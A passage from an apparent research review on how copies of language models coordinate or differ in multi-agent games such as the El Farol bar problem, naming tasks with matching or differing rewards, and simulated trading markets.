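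*Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (Takata, Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) used a much less restricted setting. Twenty copies of GPT-4o moved around a grid with a bar at its centre and exchanged messages with nearby agents. The bar became uncomfortable when at least 12 agents were inside. In ten runs of 1,000 steps, attendance settled slightly above 12.

The agents responded to crowding. Those inside the bar chose to stay 76.5% of the time when it was comfortable and 42.4% of the time when it was crowded. But their prompt gave them no score or goal, and they often wrote about meeting others and sharing good feelings. The experiment therefore shows how the models behave in a social situation, not how well they pursue a minority payoff. The copies could also communicate and had different memories, which gave them ways to act differently from one another that Chong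 and colleagues' agents lacked.

### When copies should agree and when they should differ

One-shot games show more directly how copies respond to a change in payoff. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked 16 language models and 301 people to name, for example, a city, a colour or a number. Some had only to give a valid answer, some earned a reward for matching another player, and some earned one for differing. The table shows how often two players gave the same answer, with each model paired with a copy of itself:

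| Reward | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Any valid answer | 14% | 58% |
| Matching | 31% | 72% |
| Differing | 4% | 27% |

The models shifted their answers in the direction the payoff rewarded, but they started from much more similar answers, which made matching easier and differing harder. The models varied widely. When differing was rewarded, copies of DeepSeek-R1 agreed 11% of the time, while copies of Gemma3-27B agreed 93% of the time, about as often as they did when matching was rewarded.

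Many models correctly explained that they should choose an obscure answer, but a copy with the same idea may choose the same one. Agreement fell when different models were paired, when their output was made more random, and when a model was told to list many answers and pick one at random. Telling a model that the other player was an identical copy had little effect.

The minority game is harder than these naming tasks because it has only two actions. If two copies each buy independently with probability p, they make the same choice with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is at least one half. To do better than tossing coins, the copies must differ in some way, such as by having their own records of past choices. Chong and colleagues' agents had such records but did not use them to divide evenly.

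*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports more success in one-shot games when models were told that they faced copies of themselves. Two of 13 models consistently did better than the Nash equilibrium in two-player games. Performance fell substantially in team games with four or more agents, especially when they had many possible actions. Chong and colleagues add that several of the other models did worse than the equilibrium in games that reward players for making different choices.

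### Correlated trading

Whether similar behaviour is harmful in a market depends partly on what the traders believe. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) first gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios that differed in the gap between price and value, recent price moves, volatility and analysts' views. The researchers removed the part of each model's trades that the gap could explain and measured how strongly the remainders were correlated across models.

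The correlation was higher for pairs of more capable models. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. This suggests that using models from several companies may not be enough to make traders behave differently.

The evidence is weaker than the reported significance levels suggest, because the 21 pairs come from only seven models and are not independent. The remaining correlation could also arise without shared mistakes, since two good models may react to analysts' views in the same sensible way, while a weaker model may answer less consistently.

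Ross and colleagues then simulated a market with one asset, whose true value rose from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. Net orders moved the price, much as in the earlier games. In each run, copies of a single language model traded alongside noise traders, who placed random orders. The copies saw a noisy estimate of the asset's true value.

As copies of a language model replaced noise traders, the price followed the true value more closely, because the copies agreed on roughly the right value. When all traders were language models, the average error was about 1.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models that placed larger orders in response to a given mispricing had smaller errors.

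In another test, every copy read eight comments per round claiming that the estimate of the true value was 25–30% too high. The price now became less accurate as the number of language-model traders increased. With no noise traders, the average error was five to seven times as large as with only noise traders.

This result shows how shared false information can move a market, but it is not surprising. The comments contained advice to trade on a lower estimate, and traders who follow that advice will push the price below its true value. The simulations compare only three models and do not separate capability from trading style, so they do not show that more capable models make the market riskier.

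Ballestero and colleagues cite a 2026 field study by Cao and co-authors, which found that access to generative AI made behaviour in the cryptocurrency market more uniform. They also cite research on how coordination helps firms collude at their customers' expense, so agreement can benefit the agents and still harm others.

None of these experiments gives language models the majority or dollar payoff. Ross and colleagues' traders had an estimate of the asset's value, which players in the basic dollar game lack. The closest measurement is the 72% agreement between copies when they were rewarded for matching, because two players who gain only by matching have the same incentive as majority players.

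By analogy, copies of one model might form a lasting majority in a dollar game more easily than agents with randomly drawn tables, because the copies would already tend to respond to a history in the same way and each round of agreement would reward that response. But the naming tasks had no repeated rounds, price or chance to leave before the others, so they cannot show how long such a majority would last or who would profit from it.
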